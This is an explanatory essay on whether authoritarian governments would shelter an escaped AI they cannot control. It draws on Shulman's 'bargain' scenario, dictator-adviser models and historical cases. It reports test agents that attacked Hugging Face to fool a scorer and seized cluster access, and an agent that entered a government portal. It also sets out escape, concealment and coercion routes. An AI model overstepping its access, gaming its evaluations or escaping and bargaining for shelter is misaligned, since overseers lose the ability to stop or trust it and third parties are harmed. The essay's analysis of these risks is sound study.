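# Would authoritarian regimes host an autonomous AI they could not control?

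## What would it mean for a state to host an AI it cannot command?

An uncontrolled AI is one that acts on its own and that neither its developer nor its host can reliably command, correct or shut down. A host is a state that knowingly gives such a system computers, electricity, network access or protection. An AI that escaped its developer would still need somewhere to run, and a government on bad terms with the developer's country might provide it. In return, the AI could offer technology or the ability to break into an enemy's computers.

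Whether authoritarian governments would accept such an offer is in dispute. The reluctance view holds that they would refuse because they fear any agent they cannot command. A ruler who censors the press, filters the internet and has his security services watch one another has little reason to let in an AI that answers to nobody. The advantage view holds that the same ruler would accept if the short-term gain in power or security were large enough. Each view may be right about different governments, or about one government at different times, since a state that is losing a war will weigh the offer differently from one at peace. Nobody has observed such a bargain, so both views rely on indirect evidence from how dictators pick their subordinates, how they treated earlier technologies and what rules they now write for AI.

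### AI agents and loss of control

The systems in question are AI agents. Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood explain in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* that an agent can plan a multi-step project, act, and work toward a goal with little human intervention, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a program that runs code. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and waits for the next one. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and it comes in degrees. An agent may overstep its task for a few days until engineers cut it off, or a copy of it may run for years on machines that its developer cannot find or reach.

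An incident in July 2026 showed that the milder kind is already possible. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which agents must break into software. It meant to isolate every agent from the internet and from the other agents. OpenAI let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the behaviour of AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered one another through a shared store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer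 worked so that they could fool it. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and the company's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and acknowledged that its agents had taken dangerous actions that no human directed.

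These agents were pursuing a test score, and OpenAI could still stop them. It shut down the test runs and quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them to suitable machines has the model.) The tests had also run with reduced safeguards. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with the software and instructions that surround its public product, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), which uses the attack as its running example, lists breaking in and breaking out as things AI systems have already done, and full escape as still hypothetical in October 2026.

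Opinions differ on how long that will last. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a covert, lasting deployment inside an AI company within six months. This is her personal view, drawn largely from one incident, and the scenario doesn't involve a foreign government.

By December 2026, there were no public reports of a state sheltering an uncontrolled AI. The lack of reports is weak evidence on its own, because a government that made such a deal would try hard to keep it secret. It is stronger evidence when combined with Sourbut's point about full escape, since there has probably been no escaped AI to shelter.

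### What an escaped system would need, and what it could pay

An advanced AI system needs many chips, in buildings with a large and steady supply of electricity. It also needs a network connection for most of what it might do in the outside world, and people to replace failed parts and install new ones, at least until robots can do the work. And it needs someone to stop the police, a creditor or a foreign air force from shutting the building down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the power of nations to depend both on how capable their AI systems are and on how many AI chips they have to run them. A fugitive system would face the same limit, because a stolen set of weights can do little on a handful of chips.

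A state is only one possible source of these things. Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, described several others in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. An escaped AI could steal cryptocurrency and hire people online, though Shulman doubted that even tens of billions of stolen dollars would build a military on the scale of a nation's. He also pointed out that giant server farms are few and easy to identify, so an AI that had secretly taken over its developer's machines might do better to stay there and let people go on supplying it.

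Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worries about more scattered AIs, which he calls "sovereign agents". According to a summary by the Romanian outlet Digi24, *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, they would acquire computing power, copy themselves across networks and resist attempts to stop them. They would not need a government's consent to do this. An agent might become sovereign because someone told it to survive, because its task never ended, or because it concluded that continuing to exist was the best way to finish the job.

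A government could add size and protection. It can build a large data centre in the open, connect it to the grid and defend it with soldiers. In return, the AI would give up concealment, since at least one government would know where it was. Hosting therefore looks most attractive to a system whose developer has already detected it, or to one that has to grow faster than it could while hidden. A system that could stay undetected inside a rich company would have less reason to negotiate with anyone.

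The July attack shows, on a small scale, what an AI could offer a state in return for hosting it. The agents found and used previously unknown flaws in software that other organisations rely on, and intelligence agencies stockpile such flaws for their own use. Shulman had much larger contributions in mind: more accurate weapons, and analysis of sensor data good enough to find an enemy's hidden nuclear submarines. Those would require systems far more capable than the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

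### Shulman's bargain and Patel's objection

In Shulman's account, if the great powers distrust one another and race to build advanced AI, those that fall behind will give a great deal for access to the newest systems. An AI that had escaped and copied its own weights could then offer a deal to the leaders of North Korea, China or Russia. The government would supply physical infrastructure and labour to build robots or server farms that the AI would control. In return, the AI would supply what Shulman called "various technological goodies", which would give the country the power to catch up. He granted that there would be obvious problems of trust.

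Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to think that helping an AI build robot armies was a sound strategy, and he hoped that even China or Russia would turn down such a Faustian bargain. He allowed that the AI might get help by posing as a human group, such as a crime syndicate that no ordinary cloud company would serve. That is a real danger, but a government is a host only if it knows what it is sheltering, and Patel's objection concerns governments that know.

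Part of Shulman's answer is that some of the benefits would be immediate and easy to check. A ministry can see that software opens an enemy's network, or that a new design performs better than the old one, without trusting the AI that supplied it. Such checks help because they let the two sides trade in small steps, but they cover only goods already delivered. The danger lies in what the AI will do with a server farm two years later, which the ministry cannot check in the same way. A cautious government might instead offer to host the AI under guard, sheltering it while confining it, watching it and limiting its connections.

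Shulman also argued that the AI could tell a government that if it refuses, the leading powers will press ahead anyway, or some other state or organisation will take the deal. How well this works depends on whether the government believes that its refusal would change nothing. A weak state with strong enemies may well believe it. The argument is weaker if only a few states have enough chips to be worth approaching, because they could agree to refuse. Shulman thought that the major powers share an interest in preventing AI from overthrowing every human government. He left another risk out of the AI's pitch. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one state's loss of control over its AI endangers all the others, and that states may sabotage a rival's AI project to survive, through covert cyberattacks or physical damage to data centres. If so, a government that took in an uncontrolled AI would risk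 attack by other states as well as betrayal by the AI.

The AI could also use threats. It could promise to spare a cooperative country from a destructive attack, or threaten the life of a leader whose movements it had learned by hacking, and it could negotiate with more skill and more secret information than any human. This part of Shulman's answer assumes an enormously capable system. It also changes the question, because a ruler who gives in to save his life is acting under coercion rather than seeking an advantage, and his general attitude to control may hardly matter. The reluctance view and the advantage view disagree most about rulers who are free to refuse.

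Shulman offered the Spanish conquest of Mexico as a historical parallel. Most of the fighters who brought down the Aztec empire were local people with grievances against it. They allied with a small, dangerous group of newcomers, who later subjugated them too. So people do make such bargains when they hate a nearer enemy more. But modern rulers know how that alliance ended, and Patel could cite the same story as a reason for them to refuse.

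### Four acts that are easy to confuse

Much of what looks like evidence on hosting concerns something else that states do with AI.

Many governments use commercial AI from abroad, which the supplier can withdraw. After the US government blocked access to Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic, the main reaction in other countries, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, was concern that Washington held a "kill switch" over the models they depended on. An uncontrolled AI presents a different problem, because nobody can turn it off.

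A state that builds its own advanced AI owns the machines, sets the training and starts out in command. It may lose command later, and it may take foolish risks in a race, but its officials can tell themselves at every step that they will keep control of the system. A state that steals an AI also starts out in command. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to guard the weights of the most advanced models because a thief needs them to run a copy. A state that steals the weights runs the copy on its own computers, can delete it and has not agreed to any terms with it, although the copy may still misbehave.

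Hosting differs from all of these because the AI is a party to the deal, and because the government hands over machines that it may be unable to take back. A regime that eagerly buys, builds and steals AI wants the technology and the power it brings, but this doesn't show that it would accept that power without command. Nor do strict rules for commercial chatbots show that a regime would refuse to host, since a government that demands obedience when it can get it easily might accept less control in an emergency.

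One of these acts can also lead to another. Suppose a state steals or trains a model, and its engineers discover that they can no longer reliably correct it or shut it down. If the leadership learns this and keeps the model running because the results are useful, the state has become a host without receiving an offer. This route requires less of a ruler than Shulman's, since he only has to put off a decision.

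### Three kinds of control

The view that authoritarian regimes would be reluctant to host an AI they could not control is based on their habit of controlling information, networks and their own security services. They would lose something different in each of these areas by hosting one.

A government controls information by deciding what citizens and officials may read, hear and say. It can extend this control to AI through content rules, which govern what an AI system may say rather than what it may do. A state hosting an AI it could not command could not rely on such rules. It would have to accept a persuasive source inside the country whose statements it could not correct and which might pass the state's secrets to others.

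Control over networks means knowing who is connected, filtering traffic and cutting connections when necessary. An agent that is good at breaking into foreign systems can also break into domestic ones, and may do so without orders. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent carrying out a research task entered an Australian government portal for health statistics and reached non-public files. OpenAI did not tell the Australian authorities until September, UA.News reported in *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). A host would face that risk permanently. It could keep the AI offline, but would then lose most of the cyber power that made the offer attractive.

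Control over the security services matters most for a ruler's personal survival. He keeps soldiers and secret policemen in line by watching, paying and punishing them. If an uncontrolled AI took over part of their work, such as surveillance or cyber operations, he could no longer use punishment to keep that part loyal. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) describes a powerful rogue AI as a new class of threat actor, with motives unlike those of people, that might be impossible to deter or threaten. One reason, according to Shulman, is that developers create and discard copies of a model all the time in training, so the resulting system may care little about losing any single copy. Generous and colleagues, who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, were concerned with the defence of the United States, but a government that hosted such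 a system on its own soil would have the same difficulty.

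## Why would a regime built on control fear such an AI?

An authoritarian ruler might refuse to host an AI he could not control for several reasons. The AI could come to govern through him or push his party aside, and he could neither punish it nor count on its loyalty. A foreign intelligence service might also have sent it. The evidence is much better for some of these fears than for others. Some would also trouble any government, so those fears cannot explain why Beijing would be more reluctant than Washington.

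### Capture from within

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that autocrats have usually had more to fear from their own subordinates than from popular uprisings. A general or a chief of police can overthrow the ruler, or leave him in office and make the decisions for him. An AI that became the ruler's most trusted adviser would have the same opportunity, and would need to win over only one person. In a Spotmedia interview, *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari contrasts this with the United States, where an AI that had learned to manipulate the president might still meet opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups.

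The contrast is sharpest for a personalist regime, in which one leader, rather than a party or an army, holds decisive power. Where a party committee still makes the major decisions, the AI would have to persuade several people, some of whom would gain by exposing a colleague who relied on a dangerous AI. Harari is also writing about taking over a country, which is harder than finding shelter in one. An AI seeking shelter needs only one willing host with enough chips. A democracy, with its many centres of power, contains many people who might take it in, although none of them could offer it an army's protection.

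A subordinate can take over a ruler's work without taking his title. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) explains how this happened in imperial China. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor, who founded the Ming dynasty, abolished the office of prime minister so that all executive power would lie with the throne. No one person could answer every report and petition from the provinces, so the court came to depend on a Grand Secretariat, whose secretaries read each document and attached a proposed reply. Only the emperor could approve the reply, in red ink, or write a different one. Approving a draft took a stroke of the brush, while rejecting it meant reviewing the whole matter and writing a new answer, so the drafts tended to be approved. The emperor kept the right to decide but lost much of the ability, because he could not check what he was signing, a problem Niu calls a verification gap.

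Two older cases show other ways the same gap can open. After the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors let palace eunuchs carry documents past the slow civil service so that military orders would travel faster. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If a famine report reached him after he had approved a campaign, it could no longer affect that decision. Under the Qin, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer, and the others learned that they could be punished for honest reports. An AI adviser could both choose the documents and draft the replies. It might also tell the ruler what he liked to hear. Niu cites research in which language models agreed with users who were plainly wrong.

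Niu writes about the ordinary office use of AI and thinks that talk of sudden loss of control distracts from this slower kind. An uncontrolled AI could follow the same route on purpose, but only if it worked close to the ruler's decisions. An AI that a regime kept in a remote data centre and used to break into foreign networks would not draft decrees, but it would still report what it found in those networks. If nobody else could read the enemy's files, the leadership would have to take these reports on trust, which would put the ruler in the Ming emperor's position on that one subject.

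The Ming case also counts against the reluctance view. Hongwu wanted all executive power for himself and abolished the highest office to get it, but the workload was so heavy that a substitute for the office emerged anyway. Niu observes that modern decision-makers often willingly submit to algorithmic advice for efficiency.

Democracies can fall into the trap too. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Niu also discusses, the tax authority's algorithm marked families as likely fraudsters, and officials who could in principle have overruled it pursued the families for debts. A parliamentary inquiry later condemned this, but a dictatorship is less likely to hold one. Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where state capacity and digitalisation were higher. Niu suspects that capable bureaucracies absorb their failures before anyone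 outside notices, though they may also have fewer failures. Either way, the figures cover only the failures that became public, and a ruler may know of more.

### Neither punishment nor loyalty

A ruler who suspects a human subordinate can frighten him. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) argues that this would not work on an AI agent, and he compares applying criminal law to such a system with reading a statute to a horse. Criminal law guides people's behaviour by threatening them, and authoritarian states have long practice at this. They can follow a suspect, charge him with sedition, espionage or treason, and imprison him. But an AI agent has no body to detain and, in Veitch's view, only imitates emotions such as fear. It can also move to other machines, change or multiply very quickly.

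Ideology fails to control an AI for a related reason. Strong states rely on loyalty, sacrifice, honour and commitment to the nation or the Party, and Veitch thinks a machine can at most simulate these. An AI could therefore work against the regime, as a disloyal minister might, and the regime would have neither of its usual means of stopping it.

Veitch argues from legal theory rather than tests of AI systems, and he goes too far when he calls attempts to motivate AI agents futile. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a test score, so training can evidently give a system something like an aim. An AI that offered a government a bargain would have to be seeking something the government had. If it needed chips and electricity, the government could threaten to withhold them, without any appeal to fear or patriotism. Prison also both deters people and stops the prisoner from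 doing further harm. A state that held the only copy of an AI on its own machines could stop it from doing further harm by destroying the machines, even if the prospect had no effect on the AI's behaviour.

However, this hold weakens with time. Once the AI has copies abroad, or runs systems that the state cannot do without, cutting off its power may hurt the state more than the AI. A government with foresight would see that its bargaining position gets worse after the first day. That seems a better reason to refuse to host the AI than the one Veitch gives, because it applies even to an AI that responds well to incentives.

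The missing loyalty may matter less than Veitch supposes. Rulers have often employed able people they did not trust, and in formal models of treason they weigh a minister's competence against the danger he poses. Veitch himself expects authoritarian governments to try to align AI with their values first and discover the limits of this later. He does not predict that they will refuse to host it. He adds that regimes which justify their rule by economic growth need the productivity that AI promises, even though it may leave them with many redundant and disaffected citizens. His argument therefore explains why a regime might come to regret hosting such an AI, but it would explain a refusal only if the regime had accepted the argument beforehand.

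### The Party displaced

Elon Musk claims to have warned Chinese leaders in person that a digital superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, could usurp the power of the Communist Party. According to Butts, in *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*, he met high-ranking officials during a three-day visit to China at the end of May 2023. He thought the warning had "resonated", because no government wants an AI to unseat it. He took China's new AI regulation as a sign that its leaders were concerned about this risk.

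Musk's story is second-hand evidence of what Chinese leaders think. Futurism noted that he told it in July 2023, in a live Twitter conversation with US congressmen Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. He wanted governments to regulate AI together, and he believed the biggest obstacle outside China was the worry that Beijing would stay out and gain an advantage. Describing Chinese leaders as already alarmed helped his case. He also called himself "kind of pro-China" and had a factory in Shanghai.

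Musk's warning is unlikely to have prompted the regulation, because work on it was well under way before he arrived. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released draft rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) in April 2023, according to the timeline in *Artificial Intelligence* by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. It published the final rules about six weeks after his visit and the day after the conversation.

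Officials could have revised the text after hearing Musk, but what they published shows little sign of concern about superintelligence. MERICS links the draft to the regulator's focus on controlling online content, and the final version required public chatbots to pass a review. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that Beijing does see AI as a threat to the Party, and singles out the danger that chatbots could destabilise society. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, points out that California's new AI law requires companies to plan for a system that exceeds human control, while China's rules concentrate more on information control and data protection. Chinese officials have spoken about loss of control on other occasions, and those statements are better evidence than Musk's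 impression of a meeting.

Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he argues that nobody knows how to predict or control artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or surpasses people across all mental work. He infers that the Chinese Communist Party would disempower itself if it let a Chinese company build such a system, and so has no incentive to allow it. In an interview with Davies, in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, he said that China and the United States should each set national safety standards for their own purposes. On this account, self-interest is enough to make each country restrain itself without a treaty.

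The inference holds for leaders who accept the premise. Tegmark himself says that a "delusional hope" of controlling AGI drives the race to build it, and a leadership that shares the hope will see no conflict between the project and its own survival. (The Party had reasons to fear the internet too, and still let it in.)

His argument also concerns building an AI, not hosting one. If Beijing forbids a Chinese company to build an uncontrollable system, that system may never exist, but an AI that has already escaped can, as Shulman pointed out, take its offer to a rival. A party afraid of displacement might then fear the AI more in the rival's hands than in its own. Addison describes a similar pressure in *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*. He argues that a superintelligence Beijing kept as a confined servant would be less capable than an equivalent one elsewhere, and that China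 would in effect let the runner-up win the race. This is a newspaper columnist's speculation, not evidence of official thinking, but officials could reason the same way.

Tegmark applies the same logic to Washington, so it gives no reason to expect authoritarian governments to be especially reluctant. A separate reason might be that a dictator displaced by an AI has more to lose personally than an elected president. He may lose his life, and the people around him may go to prison, whereas democratic politicians expect to leave office and usually keep their freedom and property when they do. But a dictator also has more to lose if a foreign enemy or a domestic rival defeats him, and he might want the AI's help against either.

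### Suspicion of a trap

Suppose an AI built by an American company contacts the Chinese, Russian or North Korean security service, claims to have escaped, and offers access to American networks. The officers who received the message would have to consider whether American intelligence had sent it. This is an inference from how such services work, with indirect support from Chinese statements about American AI. The suspicion doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence, so it could influence even officials who regard rogue machines as science fiction.

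In the 1920s the Soviet secret police ran a fake monarchist underground, the Trust, to lure émigrés and foreign agents into the country. Russian intelligence officers who know this part of their services' history have reason to be wary of an ally who turns up at a convenient moment.

Even if the AI produced good results, intelligence officers could still suspect that it was working for the United States. Intelligence services give double agents true secrets to pass on so that the other side will trust them, and an American operation could give an AI real software flaws to reveal for the same purpose. The officers might ask for something so damaging that Washington would never give it away, but they would have to guess how much Washington was willing to lose. Questioning the AI would also be of limited use. Its makers could have trained it to behave differently under conditions the officers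 could not know, so it might reveal nothing even under long, expert examination.

*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, listed six major risks from AI in an official journal. He began with the threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security, and blamed hostile forces who use generative AI to fabricate rumours and stir up confrontation. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China. Chen was worried about people who use AI as a weapon, but a ministry that sees American models this way would presumably suspect that the United States was behind an AI that arrived with an offer of help.

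Distrust of a technology's source doesn't always keep people from using it, though. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* reports the accusation and Beijing's reply that it is unfounded. The alleged method, distillation, means training one's own model on another model's answers. If the agencies are right, Chinese developers trust the answers of American models enough to build on them. But distillation gives those developers their own model on their own machines, whereas a host would be running the American system itself, so the comparison supports only a limited conclusion about hosting.

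An intelligence service that suspected the AI might still host it under guard. Services that doubt a defector tend to question him somewhere secure, because he may be genuine and turning him away would waste whatever he knows. Suspicion would also depend on where the AI came from. Moscow would worry less about an American plot if the AI had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, although it would then have to consider a Chinese one. If a state's own engineers lost control of a model they had trained, the leadership would have much less reason to suspect a foreign plant.

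### Vulnerable is not the same as reluctant

Harari's argument is the best known of these, but he expects a suspicious dictator to let such an AI in. In a passage of *Nexus* that Newwz Space reposted, he writes that "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield is probably the dictators". He thinks the easiest way for an AI to seize power would be to ingratiate itself with "some paranoid Tiberius". Tiberius was the Roman emperor who withdrew to Capri and relied on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, before having him executed in AD 31. Harari's claim that dictatorships are easy to capture therefore fits the advantage view at least as well as the reluctance view.

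Vulnerability makes people careful only if they can see the danger in time. People vulnerable to fraud often take no precautions, because fraud works by making them feel safe. Capture by an adviser works much the same way. The Ming emperors went on approving drafts, and each approval was a sensible way to get through the day's papers. A ruler whose AI brought him accurate intelligence every morning would likewise have no obvious moment to become alarmed.

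The danger would lead a ruler to refuse the AI only if he recognised it before he came to depend on the AI, believed it applied to him, and cared more about losing power some years away than about what the AI could do for him this year. Men who have survived decades of plots may think they are good at handling dangerous subordinates, and so doubt that the danger applies to them. Some fears are more likely than others to meet these conditions. Suspicion of a foreign trap would arise at the first contact, and security officers have the training and the motive to raise it. Capture may be the larger danger, but it is much harder to notice while it is happening. Displacement falls between the two, because a leader can grasp it in advance but has to believe in an AI far beyond any he has seen. So if a regime did refuse, it might well do so because it distrusted the Americans, and we would learn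 little from this about how it would treat an AI whose origin it trusted.

The ruler may also not make the decision himself. A security chief competing with other agencies could give an AI some chips and a network connection, describe it to the leadership as a domestic cyber programme, and report only its successes. He would control the ruler's information as the Tang eunuchs controlled the emperor's papers. Even a ruler as afraid of losing control as the reluctance view supposes could not refuse an offer he had never heard about.

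## When do rulers employ capable servants they cannot trust?

The subordinates most able to help a dictator are also the most able to betray him. Scholars call this the loyalty–competence trade-off. A gifted general, for example, is more likely than a dull one to win a war, but also more likely to seize power afterwards. An uncontrolled AI that offered its services would present an extreme form of the same problem, so the choices rulers have made about ministers, generals and guards are some of the better indirect evidence on whether authoritarian regimes would host one.

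### A dictator, a vizier and an enemy

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built an early formal model of the trade-off between competence and loyalty in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). A dictator chooses how competent a vizier, or chief adviser, to appoint. An enemy then appears and offers the vizier a reward for changing sides. The dictator can't tell whether the enemy is strong or weak, but the vizier can, and a more competent vizier can tell more reliably. If the vizier betrays the dictator to a strong enemy, the dictator falls and the vizier collects the reward. If the enemy is weak, the dictator survives and punishes the vizier.

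Competence here means only the ability to judge how much danger the dictator is in. The dictator wants a vizier who can do this, because preparing for enemies who pose no threat is wasteful. But the same ability lets the vizier judge when treason is safe. A vizier without it stays loyal because he fears joining the losing side. Threats do little to restrain a competent vizier, since a fallen dictator cannot punish him. The dictator's promises do little either, because no court will make him keep them.

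In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists compared this "toy model" to the simplified atom taught in school physics. He wrote that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts.

### The price of treason

In a simplified example, the enemy is strong with probability 0.3, loyalty is worth 1 to the vizier, and punishment for a failed plot is a loss of 10. A vizier who knows nothing about the enemy's strength would collect the bribe if the enemy is strong and be punished if it is weak. He gains from treason only if 0.3 × bribe − 0.7 × 10 is more than 1, which requires a bribe of about 26.7. A vizier who knows that the enemy is strong would accept any bribe above 1, because he risks no punishment. If he knows that the enemy is weak, no bribe tempts him, because he would never receive it. Without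 the punishment, the bribe needed to tempt the uninformed vizier falls to about 3.3, while the informed vizier's threshold stays at 1.

Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, derive a general formula for a later version of the model, in which they call the adviser a lieutenant. Every lieutenant in this version notices real danger, but the less competent ones also see danger where there is none. One who sees no danger stays loyal whatever the enemy offers. One who does see danger betrays the leader if the reward is greater than

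w + (1 − θ) × ((1 − q) / q) × (w + π)

where w is his pay for loyalty, π the punishment for a failed betrayal, q the probability that the leader really is vulnerable, and θ the lieutenant's competence, from 0 to 1. With the figures from the illustration, the formula gives these prices:

| Competence (θ) | Chance that the danger he sees is real | Bribe needed if a failed plot costs him 10 | Bribe needed if nobody can punish him |
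|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 26.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 13.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Veitch's point that a state cannot frighten an AI agent therefore matters less the better informed the agent is. An AI that read the enemy's files every day would know more about the regime's prospects than anyone at court, and fear would not restrain a human minister who knew as much either. This model gives a ruler who is willing to employ such a minister no new reason to reject the AI.

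The lack of punishment matters most for a mediocre AI. A mediocre human official is loyal because he fears being punished if he guesses wrong. Without that fear, the bribe needed to turn him falls by almost nine-tenths. So a mediocre AI won't be as safe for a ruler as a mediocre official unless the ruler finds something the AI stands to lose.

Rulers can use pay to keep servants at every level of competence. Even a perfectly informed lieutenant will stay for his wage alone if it is more than anyone else would pay him. A ruler would presumably have to offer an AI chips and electricity instead, and only a rich state could outbid most rivals for its services. Unlike a minister's gold, more chips would also make the AI more capable, because it could run more copies of itself and do more work, including work against its host.

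### Why insecure rulers settle for mediocrity

The ruler has to weigh the risk of treason against the value of good advice. In the same illustration, suppose that nine enemies in ten can pay a bribe above 1, but only one in ten can pay above 26.7. The dictator then falls in 27 per cent of challenges (0.3 × 0.9) with the informed vizier and 3 per cent with the uninformed one. But the uninformed vizier reports danger every time unless somebody has bribed him, so the dictator takes precautions in 90 per cent of challenges, compared with 3 per cent under the informed vizier. If these are the only two candidates, the dictator should choose the uninformed one if keeping power is worth more than about 3.6 times the cost of the precautions.

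Egorov and Sonin prove that a dictator chooses a more competent lieutenant if the dictator is unlikely to be vulnerable, if he has less to lose by falling, or if precautions are more burdensome. A leader who expects to be executed after losing power will therefore choose loyal mediocrities, while one who can expect a comfortable retirement can risk appointing clever ministers.

In their later paper, Egorov and Sonin explain how a leader can put himself in the second position. Repressing the opposition makes a challenge less likely in the next period. It also gives him a reputation for repression, so whoever overthrows him will have reason to repress him in turn, for fear he might come back. He now has more to lose, so he replaces able subordinates with loyal ones and makes worse decisions on their advice. Once he has repressed one opponent, he has no good reputation left to protect and will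 repress the next one too. Gentler dictatorships are possible in the model, and Egorov and Sonin point to nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once. But a dictatorship in which every winner represses the loser is always an equilibrium, because a leader who expects to be repressed anyway gains nothing by showing mercy.

The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it explains the invasion of Ukraine after the event, which is easier than predicting it. It acknowledges an exception, Francisco Franco, who brought in technocratic reformers in the late 1950s, about two decades into his rule over Spain. It also cites four empirical studies that find the trade-off in practice, but all four are about China, so they provide little evidence about Russia or North Korea.

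If the theory is right, the long-serving, repressive leader of a personalist regime is the ruler least likely to want a brilliant adviser, whether human or machine. That supports the view that authoritarian regimes would be reluctant to host an autonomous AI. But such a leader also gets the worst advice on whether an AI is dangerous, because the people assessing its offer would be mediocre people he chose for their loyalty. If they told him the system was a tool under their control, he might host it without considering that it could betray him.

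### Stalin's officers and Hitler's

In the historical cases in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, rulers sometimes removed capable servants they distrusted and sometimes employed them. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin had thousands of army officers dismissed, imprisoned or shot. Before the German attack of June 1941 he brought back many of the survivors. Konstantin Rokossovsky, for example, came out of prison in 1940 and became one of the most successful Soviet commanders of the war. These men had good reason to hate Stalin, but he gave them commands because he needed officers who could fight.

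Saddam Hussein, and Hitler in the last years of the war, also faced great danger and preferred loyalists. Saddam filled the main military and security posts with relatives and men from his home region. After officers tried to kill him in July 1944, Hitler relied even more on party men. In January 1945 he gave an army group facing the Soviet advance to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who had almost no experience commanding troops in the field. Loyalists could also defect. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995.

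These cases differ in where the danger came from. Stalin's main threat in 1941 was a foreign army, and he had already destroyed anyone at home who might have led a coup. Hitler's own officers had just put a bomb under his table, and Saddam had faced uprisings across much of Iraq in 1991. Daniel Mattingly, who studied the Chinese army, calls this the "foreign–domestic threat dilemma": able commanders become more valuable to a ruler during a foreign war, but more dangerous to him when there is a plot at home.

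The servants' alternatives also differed. Nazi Germany had little to offer a Soviet officer like Rokossovsky, a communist with a Polish father, and there was no opposition left in Moscow for him to join. In terms of the model, Stalin could employ competent officers because few enemies could offer them a large enough bribe. A German general in 1944 could hope that the Western Allies would treat Germany better without Hitler, so he had more to gain from a plot. This reading fits the three cases, but they were chosen to illustrate the theory and can't establish it.

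Stalin purged able officers in 1937 for fear of disloyalty, then turned to such officers again within four years. His example shows that a ruler's past treatment of capable servants can be a poor guide to what he will do under attack. If an AI offered help to a government that was under attack from abroad and had no organised opposition at home, that government's situation would be much like Stalin's in 1941.

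### Servants who could not take the throne

Some rulers looked for able men who could not replace them. Byzantine custom barred eunuchs from the throne, and emperors trusted them with offices that might have tempted a nobleman to rebel. In the 550s the eunuch Narses completed the conquest of Italy for the emperor Justinian. Later emperors hired Scandinavian mercenaries, the Varangian Guard, partly because foreigners had no family at court and no claim to the throne.

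A ruler might well see an AI in the same way. It has no dynasty, home province or regiment that would accept it as head of state, so a ruler used to watching for ambitious men may not see it as a rival, even if it is ambitious. If it had escaped, its makers would be hunting it, so it would also depend on its protector more than a native general does.

Such servants sometimes turned against their rulers. The Tang eunuchs who controlled the emperor's papers also came to command the palace army, and in the ninth century they installed and killed emperors without taking the throne themselves. The Mamluks were slave soldiers whom the sultans of Egypt bought abroad. In 1250 they murdered Sultan Turanshah, and their commanders then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years.

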